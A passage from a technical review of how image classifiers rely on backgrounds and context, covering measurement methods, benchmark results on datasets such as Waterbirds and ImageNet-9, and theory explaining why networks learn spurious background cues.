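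A second measure, locality, shows whether the difference between the two runs is still concentrated at the cue's original position:

$$L_l = \frac{\sum_u M_l(u)\, \|h_l(u) - h'_l(u)\|_2}{\sum_u \|h_l(u) - h'_l(u)\|_2} .$$

The sums run over all positions $u$, including the class token in a transformer. A locality of 0.4 means that 60% of the difference lies elsewhere, such as in cells over the bird. Locality does not measure whether the prediction uses this difference, so the researchers also needed withdrawability.

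Wang and Lu also applied both measures to UrbanCars, a dataset of city and country cars with two spurious cues. The background matches the type of car in 95% of training images, and so does a second object placed in the scene. They analysed the two cues separately.

A cue counted as "locked in" at the first of three consecutive layers with withdrawability of 0.2 or less. The table gives the median lock-in depth as a fraction of the network's depth, and the range containing the middle half of the cases.

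| Dataset | Network | Cases with lock-in | Median depth | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 90.8% | 0.61 | 0.54–0.69 |
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/16 | 93.1% | 0.57 | 0.50–0.65 |
| UrbanCars | ResNet-50 | 86.2% | 0.66 | 0.57–0.75 |
| UrbanCars | ViT-B/16 | 89.4% | 0.62 | 0.54–0.71 |

On Waterbirds, the median falls around the tenth of the ResNet's 16 blocks and the seventh of the transformer's 12. In about 80% to 89% of the cases where both changes occurred, locality had halved from its initial value before lock-in began. So the background's influence usually spread to other positions while replacing the original positions could still undo much of its effect.

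### How far the replacement results can be trusted

The replacement values come from an image with a real background, so the network never processes a blank region. The combination can still be unnatural, because cells over the bird may already contain information about a lake while the cells around them come from a forest.

The results depend somewhat on the replacement background. Wang and Lu compared opposite-type backgrounds with backgrounds chosen at random from the whole collection. Across 2,312 images, the lock-in depths under the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.79, and for 60% of images they differed by no more than a tenth of the network. Replacing a background with another of the same type, such as one lake with another, did not produce the same pattern. Widening the replaced area delayed lock-in but did not prevent it.

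Some loss of withdrawability results from how a transformer makes its prediction. If the classifier reads only the class token, replacing the image patches after the last block cannot change the prediction, so lock-in at the very end of such a network would be uninformative. Lock-in after seven of twelve blocks is more informative, because the remaining five blocks can still pass information from the patches to the class token.

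In a ResNet-50, only an average and a linear layer follow the last block, so withdrawability at that point is exactly the share of the change in the class score that comes from the replaced cells. The researchers replaced every cell that was at least a quarter background. If withdrawability is still below 0.2, more than 80% of the background's effect must come from cells that are over three quarters bird. This is possible because these cells' receptive fields cover the whole image, but it would be surprising because such cells are usually a minority and count no more in the average than the others. Applying the final layer to each cell separately, as Karjauv did, would show whether the effect is that concentrated in these cells.

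A further experiment supports the claim that the lock-in point matters. Wang and Lu trained a small module to estimate the cue-free values from the rest of the image and inserted its estimates at different layers. Worst-group accuracy was 6.1 to 8.6 percentage points higher with the best layer before lock-in than with the best layer after it. They chose both layers using the correct answers, so this comparison does not measure how well the module would work in practice.

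### Represented and used

A network can contain information about a cue without using it to choose a class. Researchers often test for this information by training a simple classifier to detect the cue, such as water, from the network's activations. If the classifier succeeds, they call the cue decodable. But if 95% of the waterbirds in a dataset appear on water, the classifier can do well at detecting water just by recognising waterbirds. *ICON Decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of tests that examine one concept at a time, which can flag concepts that are merely correlated with the outcome or with each other.

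Gröbner, Arnold and Clement (2026), in *Representation Is Not Reliance*, looked for visual patterns that encoded a shortcut in a model trained on biased data. The patterns predicted the class in the biased images but became less useful when the bias changed. The researchers could still separate the same patterns in a second model trained without the bias, and the patterns predicted the class again when the researchers restored the biased mix of images. The second model had therefore learned to represent the shortcut even though its training gave it no reason to rely on it.

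In the biased model, Gröbner, Arnold and Clement traced the patterns through most of the layers, and the patterns weakened only in the final stage, where the network averages over positions. When they intervened to weaken the patterns, the model's reliance on the shortcut changed, which they could not have shown just by decoding the patterns.

Context scores don't include the final layer's weights, so they are closer to evidence of what a classifier represents than of what it relies on. Wang and Lu's method measures an effect on a class score, but only for images in which removing the cue lowered that score by at least 0.5.

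### Agreement with object and context scores

The different kinds of evidence agree most easily on a feature that is active over the surroundings, depends on them and affects the prediction, such as one that detects the water around a drake. The table compares this hypothetical feature with three others. The last column refers to replacing the background's values with those from another scene.

| Feature | Where it is active | Likely human label | Object and context scores | Effect of replacement on the prediction |
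|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water around a drake | Surroundings | Spurious | High context score | Large in early layers |
| Grass, but active over a cow's flank | Object | Core, if people rely on the heatmap | High context score | Large in early layers, small in late ones |
| Wheels, on a car or on a bicycle behind it | Both | Core for "car" | Both near zero | None if the car's wheels are enough |
| Sky, with no weight in the final layer | Surroundings | None, since its importance is zero | High context score | None |

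The grass feature is the most likely to mislead someone who relies on location. Features like it should be more common in transformers than in convolutional networks because attention carries information farther. A relevance map for the wheel feature would show both sets of wheels, which the object and context scores don't capture. The scores for the sky feature correctly measure its response, but that response doesn't affect the prediction.

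Human labels add information that none of the automatic methods provides. A context score shows that a feature changes when the background is removed, but not whether the feature responds to water, grass or another animal. People can tell which, but they have to decide where the object ends. The workers counted a car's body as separate from its wheel, even though the two nearly always occur together and the body is good evidence for a wheel.

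A researcher could check the labels and the scores against each other. ImageNet's validation images have bounding boxes, so it would be possible to compute an object score and a context score for each of Salient ImageNet's 1,160 pairs of class and feature. If the labels and scores measure related properties, the 160 features labeled spurious should have higher context scores, relative to their object scores, than the 1,000 labeled core. Features that broke this pattern would be good ones to trace back to the pixels.

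Replacing a feature's activation can also connect its context score to the prediction. In a network with a linear final layer, a researcher can replace the activation $f_l$ with its value $f'_l$ from an image of the same object in another scene, leaving the other features unchanged. This lowers the lead of class $k$ over class $m$ by $(w_{kl} - w_{ml})(f_l - f'_l)$. These amounts add up over all the features to the total drop in the lead, so each amount shows how much its feature contributes to a change of answer.

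## Tests of whole networks on edited images

A researcher can edit an image and record the network's answer without examining any features. The answer reflects the final layer's weights, which object and context scores leave out, so a changed answer shows that the edit affected the prediction. Most of these tests compare a network's accuracy on two versions of the same photographs. The results depend on how the images are edited, because cutting, pasting and repainting can all cause errors unrelated to context.

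### Networks trained on objects or backgrounds alone

In *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016) trained one copy of AlexNet on ordinary ImageNet photographs, another on crops around the labelled objects, and a third on photographs with black boxes over the objects. They then tested each copy on all three kinds of image, with 1,000 classes to choose from.

| Training images | Ordinary photographs | Objects only | Backgrounds only |
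|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 58.2% | 50.7% | 3.8% |
| Objects only | 33.4% | 60.8% | 1.4% |
| Backgrounds only | 4.3% | 1.7% | 14.4% |

Guessing would give 0.1% accuracy, so the 14.4% in the bottom row shows that backgrounds contain a good deal of information about the class. The ordinary network reached only 3.8% on the same images, either because it had not learned most of that information or because it could not use it with a black box in the picture.

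The accuracy of the network trained on objects alone fell from 60.8% to 33.4% when the test images included the surroundings. Objects also look smaller in a whole photograph than in a crop, which may explain some of the drop. The network's training images contained no backgrounds, so it could not have learned to ignore them.

Zhu and colleagues also compared AlexNet with people, after merging the 1,000 classes into 127 broader ones. On objects alone, people were right 81.3% of the time and AlexNet 75.3%. On backgrounds alone, people were right 18.4% of the time and AlexNet 41.7%. The background comparison favours AlexNet, which had trained on 289,031 photographs with the objects blacked out. The volunteers knew the list of classes but had no such training, and they saw only 256 images. A comparison with an AlexNet trained on ordinary photographs would have been fairer.

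In *Time for a Background Check!*, Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020) tested 32 existing networks without retraining them. With a white patch over the object, an 18-layer ResNet was 0.9% accurate, and a much larger network trained on about a billion images was 5.9% accurate. The stronger networks also lost less accuracy when the researchers kept the object and replaced its background. Because these networks were better both at using the background and at coping without it, testing only one of these abilities would give a misleading picture of progress.

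On Pascal VOC photographs, accuracy fell from 95% to 75% when the background was replaced with white and to 46% when it was replaced with a texture. Both replacements remove all of the original background, so the 29-point difference must come from the new backgrounds. A fall in accuracy after a background change can therefore result from the loss of the original background, the effect of the new one, or both.

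The annotations also introduce errors. In a photograph of several ants, the boxes may cover only some of them, leaving the others in the supposed background. Sehwag and colleagues therefore put more weight on differences between networks than on the absolute figures.

### ImageNet-9 and the background gap

Pasting an object onto a new background leaves rough edges and traces of the original background. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) introduced a way to control for this. They built the ImageNet-9 dataset by sorting ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect, fish and vehicle. They then cut out the objects with an automatic outlining method and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs.

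In one version of the test set, each new background comes from another photograph of the same class. In another, it comes from a photograph of a random class. Both versions contain the same kinds of pasting error, so the difference between them,

$$\text{background gap} = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{same class}} - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{random class}} ,$$

measures the effect of losing a background that points to the right class. The table gives the results for six of the ten networks they tested.

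| Network | Training classes | Original photographs | Same-class background | Random background | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-v3 | ImageNet's 1,000 | 91.0% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | ImageNet's 1,000 | 95.6% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 11.9 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet's 1,000 | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | ImageNet's 1,000 | 95.8% | 81.7% | 73.0% | 8.7 |
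| ResNet-50 | Nine broad classes | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | Nine broad classes | 97.2% | 90.6% | 78.0% | 12.6 |

The ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet lost 13.9 points of accuracy when objects were moved to other backgrounds of the same class, and 19.9 points when they were moved to random backgrounds. The effect of the background's class is the difference, 6.0 points. Without the same-class control, a researcher would have attributed all 19.9 points to the background's class. Some of the 13.9 points may still reflect context, since open sea counts as a same-class background for a goldfish.

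The gap slightly understates the effect of a wrong background. A background from a randomly chosen class matches the object's class about one time in nine, so the gap is only eight ninths of the difference in accuracy between right and wrong backgrounds. For the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, that difference would be about 6.8 points.

Training on all of ImageNet more than halved the gap for ResNet-50, but Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain why. Dividing the nine classes into 144 finer ones reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding more images of the same classes hardly changed it.

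They also tested networks on backgrounds alone. They removed the object and filled the hole by repeating a strip of the surrounding background, because an inpainting network might put an insect back on a flower. The ResNet-50 trained on nine classes reached 43.6% accuracy, and the one trained on all of ImageNet reached 17.8%, where guessing would give 11.1%. But the filled area still reveals the size of the object's bounding box. A network trained only on objects against black scored about 23% on these images, although it had never seen a natural background. Some of the accuracy on backgrounds alone therefore probably comes from the size of the missing object.

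Xiao and colleagues also found that 87.5% of the objects in ImageNet-9 had at least one background that made the network predict the background's class. They searched for the worst case, so an object counts toward this figure even if the network classifies it correctly on almost every other background. They estimate that the network needs the background to classify about 35% of the images correctly. This estimate counts images that the network classified correctly in the original but incorrectly with a random background, so it includes errors caused by the new background or the pasting.

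### Noise in the object or the background

Adding noise avoids holes and pasted edges because it leaves the layout of the scene in place. In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) introduced RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes with outline masks. They added random noise to either the object or the background and measured how often each network was still right. If $a_{fg}$ is the accuracy with noise on the object, $a_{bg}$ the accuracy with noise on the background, and $\bar a$ their average, the relative foreground sensitivity is

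$$\mathrm{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1-\bar a)} .$$

The numerator is positive when noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background does. The denominator is the largest difference possible at the network's average accuracy, so the measure always lies between −1 and 1. For example, a network that scores 0.7 with a noisy object and 0.9 with a noisy background has an average accuracy of 0.8. Two accuracies with that average can differ by at most 0.4 (0.6 and 1.0). The actual difference is 0.2, so the relative foreground sensitivity is 0.5. A network that scores 0.4 and 0.6 has the same difference, but the largest possible difference is 1, so its relative foreground sensitivity is 0.2.

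Moayeri and colleagues kept each backbone fixed and trained a new linear layer for the ten classes. All the networks were more than 90% accurate on clean images. Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest relative foreground sensitivity, well below that of ordinary ResNets. SimCLR, a ResNet trained without labels to match altered copies of the same image, had the next lowest. CLIP's training on images and captions also lowered relative foreground sensitivity in both ResNets and transformers.

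The result for adversarial training matters for interpreting the human labels in Salient ImageNet, because Singla and Feizi took the labeled features from an adversarially trained ResNet-50. If such networks rely more on backgrounds, an ordinary ResNet-50 could have a smaller share of spurious features than they found.

At low noise levels, vision transformers were sometimes less sensitive to the object, relative to the background, than ResNets were. As the noise increased, the transformers' relative foreground sensitivity rose, while that of the ResNets stayed about the same. Larger patches lowered the transformers' relative foreground sensitivity. When Moayeri and colleagues turned the backgrounds plain grey, transformers did well, and adversarially trained ResNets and SimCLR lost the most accuracy. Training a new linear layer on the grey-background images restored high accuracy only for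 the transformers. Evidently, a linear layer could still recover enough information about the object from the transformers' features, but not from those of the other networks.

The object's class also mattered a great deal. Several networks were often more sensitive to noise around ships and birds than to noise on them. Heatmaps highlighted water and coasts for ships, and twigs and branches for birds. The heatmaps overlapped the objects to a similar degree in all the networks, even though the noise test showed large differences between them, so here too the location of the highlighted area was a poor guide to how much a network depended on it.

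Adding equal noise to every pixel puts more total noise into the larger region. Moayeri and colleagues repeated the test with equal total noise in each region and found nearly the same trends. They could not remove the test's bias towards cues that noise damages easily, such as ripples on water.

### Removing one neighbouring object

Changing a whole background alters many things at once. In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, the researchers removed a single object from each COCO photograph and filled the gap by inpainting. They then checked whether the classifier put the resulting images in a sensible order. Let $S_c(I)$ be the score for class $c$ on photograph $I$, and let $I - c$ be the photograph without that object. A classifier that is robust to context should satisfy

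$$S_c(I - d) \ge S_c(I - c)$$

for every other object $d$ in the photograph. In other words, a desk with a keyboard and no monitor should score at least as high for "keyboard" as a desk with a monitor and no keyboard.

The classifier broke this rule for at least one neighbouring object in 34% of cases. It has more chances to break the rule in photographs with many objects, so the researchers also compared $S_c(I-c)$ with the average over all the neighbours, and the rate fell to 24%. For "mouse", the classifier broke the stricter rule in more than 90% of cases, even though its average precision for that class was 0.88. The problem had not shown up in ordinary test photographs because a computer mouse usually appears next to a computer.

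In one photograph, the score for "keyboard" was 4.67 with the keyboard removed and 1.99 with the keyboard present but the monitors removed. The classifier converts each class's score to a probability separately. These scores correspond to about 99% and 88%, so it would report a keyboard in both images and be wrong only about the one without a keyboard. The violation rate counts every case where the image without the object scores higher than the image with it, whether or not this changes an answer.

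Inpainting can leave traces of the removed object, which would keep the score for that object too high. It also works badly on large gaps, so the researchers removed only objects covering less than 30% of the image. A related experiment suggests that artefacts are not the main cause of the measured effects. Using a network that labels every pixel, the researchers found that removing an object strongly affected a few classes and had little effect on most others. If the repainted areas disturbed the network in general, more classes should have been affected.

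Removing cars substantially changed how well this network marked out roads in 21% of the images, and sidewalks in 22%. The network also did worse on unedited photographs without cars. The overlap between its road area and the correct one was 0.86 in scenes with cars and 0.68 in scenes without them. Streets without cars may be harder for other reasons, but inpainting can't explain this difference because the photographs were not edited. The first test compares the same street with and without cars, so the two results together make the dependence on cars more credible.

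Some of the dependence on context is reasonable. When the researchers removed a plant from its pot, the network labelled the pot differently in half the cases, often as "trash can". An empty pot looks rather like a trash can, and the plant is good evidence of what the container is for.

### What people do with unfitting surroundings

People use context too. In *Putting visual object recognition in context*, Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019) showed volunteers COCO photographs for a fifth of a second and asked them to name the object at a marked position. When they could see only the area inside the object's bounding box, volunteers correctly named 14% of the smallest objects and 67% of the largest. Showing the whole photograph multiplied their accuracy by 4.7 for the smallest objects but by 1.1 for the largest.

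Zhang and colleagues built a network, CATNet, that processes an enlarged view of the object alongside the whole scene. Its accuracy rose by factors of 2.5 and 1.05. The direction matches the result of the Keyhole Aperture Probe, in which removing the surroundings reduced recognition most for small objects.

The researchers then pasted objects into other photographs. Surroundings from a photograph of the same class helped both people and CATNet recognise small objects. Surroundings from a different class made both less accurate than they were with no surroundings. Pasted same-class surroundings helped people less than the original surroundings did, perhaps because of visible edges or objects at the wrong relative size.

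Moderately blurring the scene did not reduce the benefit people got from context, but cutting it into 16 or more pieces and shuffling them did. An artificial texture with the same low-level statistics as the scene gave them no benefit and made them slightly less accurate. The benefit therefore depends on the scene being recognisable, not only on its colours and textures.

These results are compatible with the poor human scores on backgrounds alone, because Zhu and colleagues hid the object and asked people to choose from 127 classes, whereas Zhang and colleagues left it visible. People may be good at using a kitchen to recognise a blurry spoon even if they are bad at guessing which utensil is under a black box. The absolute scores of people and CATNet are harder to compare, because people could type any word while the network chose from 55 classes.

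### Objects at graded distances from their backgrounds

Most of these experiments divide backgrounds into those that fit the object and those that don't. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) measured the degree of mismatch between object and background in the ImageNet-OOC1k dataset. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs by inpainting, checked the results by eye, and collected 12,321 cut-out objects to paste onto these backgrounds. They tested 35 pretrained models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP.

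Accuracy was about 12 to 16 percentage points lower with the object on a plain black, white or noise background than on the original photographs, and the choice among the three backgrounds made little difference. Six representative models averaged 13.3% accuracy on the inpainted backgrounds alone. This is much higher than earlier results for networks trained on ordinary photographs, but the tests differ in other ways besides the age of the networks.

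| Test | Network | Replacement for the object | Accuracy on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | AlexNet | Black boxes | 3.8% |
| Sehwag and colleagues | ResNet-18 | White patch | 0.9% |
| Sehwag and colleagues | Largest ResNeXt | White patch | 5.9% |
| Bersch and colleagues | Average of six | Inpainted scenery | 13.3% |

An inpainted scene has no blank area to disrupt the network, which may explain part of the increase. Bersch and colleagues also chose the backgrounds by hand, and inpainting can leave traces of the object.

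About a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the missing object's class, compared with 2.9% when the researchers shuffled the classes among the backgrounds. A background often indicates the right group of classes even when it doesn't identify the exact one.

To measure similarity, Bersch and colleagues used the weights of the final layer. Each class has a list of weights, $u_i$, one for every feature, and the distance between two classes is

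$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\|u_i\|\,\|u_j\|} .$$

Two classes are close if the same features raise and lower their scores. Bersch and colleagues put the distances from ten classifiers on a common scale and averaged them. For each background, they ranked all the classes by their distance from the class of the original object. They then pasted in objects from across the whole ranking, making 953,862 images.

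Accuracy fell in all 35 models between the nearest and the most distant classes, by about 9 to 19 percentage points and by 14.5 points on average. Position and size hardly varied with distance, and differences in colour and brightness at the pasted edges did not explain the trend. Adjusting for position, size, the difficulty of each background and how easy each object is to recognise reduced the average fall to 9.9 points. The adjustment cannot account for whether a particular object visually suits a particular scene, for example in its lighting.

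The fall in accuracy is also an average over backgrounds. Accuracy tended to rise with distance on 76 of the 260 backgrounds in this test, and strongly on 25 of them. These backgrounds were more often streets, rooms and other human surroundings, while those with the steepest falls were mostly natural scenes. The researchers suggest that a natural scene may create stronger expectations about what belongs in it, but they did not test this.

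Whether accuracy falls steadily as objects and backgrounds become less related depends on the definition of distance. Accuracy also fell with distances based on classifiers that the researchers trained on features from other backbones. But when they used DINOv2 to measure how similar the example photographs of two classes were, accuracy first fell and then recovered, ending about 2 points higher than it began. Distances in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning, also gave a U-shaped curve.

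The arithmetic of the final layer may explain this. If the object and the background contribute separately to the features, as $f_{\text{obj}}$ and $f_{\text{bg}}$, the score for the object's class is $u_{\text{obj}} \cdot f_{\text{obj}} + u_{\text{obj}} \cdot f_{\text{bg}}$, plus a constant. The second term is likely to be large when the background usually accompanies a class with similar weights, so the background happens to raise the correct class's score. A background from a distant class raises it less. Part of the fall in accuracy could therefore come from a gradual loss of this contribution rather than from growing interference. This would also explain why distances based on classifier weights predict accuracy better than distances based on meaning.

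Accuracy also fell in models whose weights were not used to define distance, so the models that supplied the weights did not produce the result alone. The drop averaged 13.3 points in 21 models from unrelated families, compared with 15.4 points in the eight tested models that had contributed weights.

### Correct patches and wrong answers

Bersch and colleagues also applied the final layer of a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, to each of its 196 patches, much as Karjauv did with grid cells. The model correctly classified 57.2% of the 75,000 pasted images they used. In another 14.1%, at least 20 patches gave the object's class but the final answer was wrong. These cases, which the researchers call "found but lost", make up about a third of the model's errors.

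The correct class was among the model's top five predictions in 98.7% of these cases, most often in second place. On average, about 54 patches gave the correct class, compared with about 142 when the model recognised the object clearly. In the last layer, the patches' support for the object kept growing, while the class token, which determines the answer, moved away from it.

The class token cannot be the whole explanation, because a similar transformer that averages its patches instead had slightly more found-but-lost cases (14.9%). With averaging, the other 142 patches can outweigh the 54 that favour the object, just as grass cells can outweigh a few cow cells in a ResNet.

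To see how much of the lost information was recoverable, the researchers switched the prediction to the second-placed class when the top two scores were close, the patches supporting the second class were closer together than those supporting the first, and the two classes were dissimilar. This raised accuracy by 5.7 points, but they had chosen the thresholds on the same images, and the same rule added only 0.9 to 1.9 points in four other transformers.

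Most of the fall in accuracy with distance came from images where fewer than 20 patches gave the object's class, so the information was already weak before the model combined the patches. Found-but-lost cases became only modestly more common as the mismatch grew. Even in those cases, the experiment does not establish why the model gave the wrong answer, because the researchers observed the patches without changing them.

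### Vision-language models

Models that answer questions about images can be tested without editing the images. *ORIC* (2025) took 50 questions from a benchmark that asks whether a given object is in a photograph. The researchers kept each photograph and correct answer but asked about a different object, one whose presence or absence was unexpected in that scene. For example, a question might ask about an absent object that usually appears in such a place. Four vision-language models did well on the original questions and considerably worse on the new ones.

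This test uses unedited images, so holes, pasted edges and inpainting cannot affect the result. But the two questions concern different objects, and an unexpected object may also be smaller or harder to see. A stricter test would match the objects for size and visibility.

*SpurLens* (2025) searches for spurious cues in multimodal models, one ImageNet class at a time. For "baby pacifier", it identified a teething toy as a cue in all the models listed, perhaps because the two objects often appear together in training images. For "mountain bike", the cue was a backpack in some models and a rock or a bush in others, so a cue found in one model will not always apply to another.

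Training on language does not remove the effect of context in image classification either. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-OOC1k fell as distance increased, as did that of the other models.

### From a changed answer to the features behind it

These accuracy figures don't show which features are responsible. A new background usually changes all the features at once, and the network's answer depends only on their combined effect. Suppose two networks both score "fish" 2 points above "bird" when the fish is in the sea, and 1 point below when it is in a forest. In the first network, a feature that responds to water causes the whole 3-point drop. In the second, the water feature causes 1 point of the drop and a fin feature causes the other 2, because the fin feature also needs water next to the fin. Both networks make the same mistake on the forest image, but restoring the water feature to its value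 in the sea would correct only the first. It would put "fish" 2 points ahead again in that network, but only bring it level with "bird" in the second.

An accuracy test also misses changes that stop short of a new answer, such as a fall in the lead from 2 to 0.1.

ImageNet-9 would be a good dataset for connecting these tests with object and context scores. For each object, a researcher could swap the same-class background for a random-class one and use the final layer's weights to divide the change in the lead among the features. Averaging these shares over many images would show how much each feature contributes to the background gap. If features with high context scores also made the largest contributions, the scores would help predict errors. Otherwise, many of those features probably respond to the surroundings but have little effect on the choice of class.

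## Why features tied to the surroundings are learned and why they fail

Relying on the background can be the best available strategy for a classifier trained on photographs in which backgrounds and classes are correlated. A small calculation shows when this is true and how much worse the classifier does when the backgrounds change.

### Weighing two cues

Suppose cows and camels are equally common and a classifier has two cues. The animal's shape points to the right class in 90% of the training photographs, and the background does so in 95%. The cues are independent given the class, so a cow with a misleading shape is no more likely than other cows to have a misleading background.

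*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) proves that when any two cues are independent given the class, as these are, the best rule is to add their log-odds. A cue that is right with probability $p$ has log-odds of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 2.20 for the shape and 2.94 for the background. Each number is added if the cue points to "cow" and subtracted if it points to "camel", so a positive total means "cow" and a negative total means "camel".

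When both cues indicate "cow", the total is 5.14, which corresponds to a probability of 99.4%. When the shape indicates "cow" and the background indicates "camel", the total is negative, and the rule gives "camel" a probability of 68%. The cues disagree in 14% of the training photographs, and the rule's label matches the background in all of them, so its labels are the same as if it used only the background.

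If the shape is right 97% of the time, its log-odds rise to 3.48, and the rule follows the shape whenever the cues disagree.

| Photographs | Background right | Best training rule, 90% shape cue | 90% shape cue alone | Best training rule, 97% shape cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 95% | 95% | 90% | 97% |
| Uninformative backgrounds | 50% | 50% | 90% | 97% |
| Reversed backgrounds | 5% | 5% | 90% | 97% |

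Training on more photographs of the same kind would not change these weights. Geirhos and colleagues point out that even very large datasets contain such patterns, often because of natural relationships, such as cows grazing on grass.

The shape may also be much less reliable in some photographs than its 97% average. Suppose it is right 99% of the time in nine tenths of the photographs, but 79% of the time in the rest, where the animal is small or blurred. The shape's log-odds in these difficult photographs are 1.32, low enough that the best rule follows the background in those photographs. This rule is 98.6% accurate in training but 89.6% accurate when the backgrounds are reversed, compared with 97% for the shape alone. This assumes that the classifier can tell which photographs are difficult.

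### From context scores to a changed answer

The same classifier can be built from two features. One is +1 for a cow's shape and −1 for a camel's, and the other is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. Each is 0 when its part of the image is blank. The shape feature therefore has an object score of 1 and a context score of 0, and the background feature has the reverse. These scores don't depend on the features' weights in the final layer, but the classifier's error rate does. With the background feature's weight at 2.94, the classifier is wrong on 95% of photographs with reversed backgrounds if the shape feature's weight is 2.20, and on 3% if it is 3.48.

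More generally, suppose that each feature is a sum of an object part and a background part, $f_l = a_l + b_l$. If a new background changes $b_l$ to $b'_l$, the score for class $k$ changes by

$$\Delta z_k = \sum_l w_{kl}\,(b'_l - b_l).$$

The context score, by contrast, measures the effect of removing the background rather than replacing it.

A feature with a high context score can therefore be harmless. As in the earlier examples, its weight may be zero or equal for the competing classes, or another feature may cancel its effect. It may also respond equally to every natural background, so blanking the background changes its activation a lot but replacing grass with sand does not. The cue may also still be valid in the new scene, as when a fish appears in a different sea.

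A classifier can fail on a new background even if each feature has a low context score, because small background contributions add up. Suppose 500 features each have an activation of 1, and the background contributes 0.05 of it, so each has a context score of 0.05. Suppose also that each feature's weight is 0.1 higher for "cow" than for "camel". If a new background removes that contribution, the lead of "cow" over "camel" falls by 500 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 2.5, which changes the answer if the lead was 2.

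*Domain-Adjusted Regression* (2022) provides evidence that the weights matter in real networks. The researchers trained networks in the ordinary way, then fitted a new linear classifier to their features using labelled images from the test environment. The results suggested that the features may already be good enough for new environments, and that the main difficulty is finding a robust final classifier. In practice, labelled images from the test environment are often unavailable.

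### Learning a background cue that adds nothing

The calculation explains why a classifier would use the background when the object cue is imperfect. But networks use backgrounds even when the object's shape fully determines the class. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, identified two reasons for this in linear classifiers.

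The first reason is that training gives weight to the background early and corrects this mistake very slowly. Suppose the object cue is always right and the background cue is right with probability $p$, and both take the values +1 and −1. The boundary that leaves the widest margin between the classes ignores the background. But training usually uses gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce errors. The first step changes the object and background weights in the ratio 1 to $2p-1$, which is 1 to 0.9 when $p$ is 95%.

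Later training steps get smaller as the classifier improves. For a loss that falls exponentially with the margin, the gradients from the many matching photographs and the few mismatched ones cancel when the background weight is $\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the share of matching photographs. In this example, that weight is 1.47. The object weight keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of the training time. Once it exceeds 1.47, the classifier is right on every training photograph, but the background can still determine the prediction when the object is faint. With an object weight of 6, an object cue at a fifth of its usual strength contributes only 1.2, which is less than the background's 1.47.

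To test this in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues built a dataset in which an artificial cue matched the class in half the images. They then duplicated the matching images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Networks trained on the dataset with duplicates were more vulnerable to changes in the cue. The duplicates contained no new objects or backgrounds, so the difference must come from the proportions.

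The second reason is that a classifier needs larger weights to separate many varied objects than to separate a few. It can keep its weights small by letting the background help with the large matching group, and using the object weights mainly for the few mismatched images. A classifier with the widest margin is also the one with the smallest weights, so it takes this route. Let $r$ be the size of the object weights needed for the mismatched images alone, divided by the size needed for all the images. For a background cue of +1 or −1, Nagarajan and colleagues show that the background weight $w_b$ satisfies

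$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_b \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1 .$$

If $r$ is 0.04, the background weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the background then lowers the score of a matching image by at least 1.2, so an image with only the required margin of 1 is misclassified. As the two groups become more equal, $r$ approaches 1 and the background weight approaches zero.

### Availability and predictivity

The background is often easier to recognise than the object, though these explanations do not require it to be. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity (how often it indicates the right class) from its availability (how easily a network can extract and use it).

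They first trained networks on artificial data with two cues. One was right 90% of the time, and the other was less predictive but had a larger scale, which made it more available. They compared each network's reliance on the second cue with that of the statistically best classifier. When the difference in scale was large enough, the networks preferred the less predictive cue. This bias was stronger in deeper networks, and stronger in networks with nonlinear steps such as the ReLU than in linear ones.

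Hermann and colleagues also derived this result for very wide networks with two layers. In their approximation, a ReLU network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product $a\mu$, where $a$ is the cue's scale and $\mu$ measures how far apart it places the two classes. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to a $\mu$ of 1.28, and 85% to 1.04, so the network is more sensitive to the 85% cue if that cue's scale is at least about 24% larger. In a linear network, the scale makes no difference. This is consistent with the results of Nagarajan and colleagues, because a linear classifier can rely on a background for reasons other than how easy it is to extract.

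In images, size can have the same effect as scale. One experiment used generated pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class. An 18-layer ResNet relied too heavily on the larger shape, even when its colour was less predictive. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the object does, which may explain part of their influence.

They then trained the same type of network on Waterbirds images in which the bird matched the label 99% of the time, and varied how often the background matched it. By the log-odds rule, a classifier that detected both cues perfectly would classify by the bird as long as the background was less than 99% predictive. But as the background became more predictive, the network's accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell far more steeply than the best classifier's.

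The comparison assumes that the bird cue is as good for the network as it is for someone who knows the species. The network learned from only 1,200 images, without pretraining, and may have recognised the type of bird much less reliably. If it could get the class right from the bird only 80% of the time, it would do best to follow a background that predicts the class 90% of the time. Low availability may therefore act partly by making the cue less predictive for the network.

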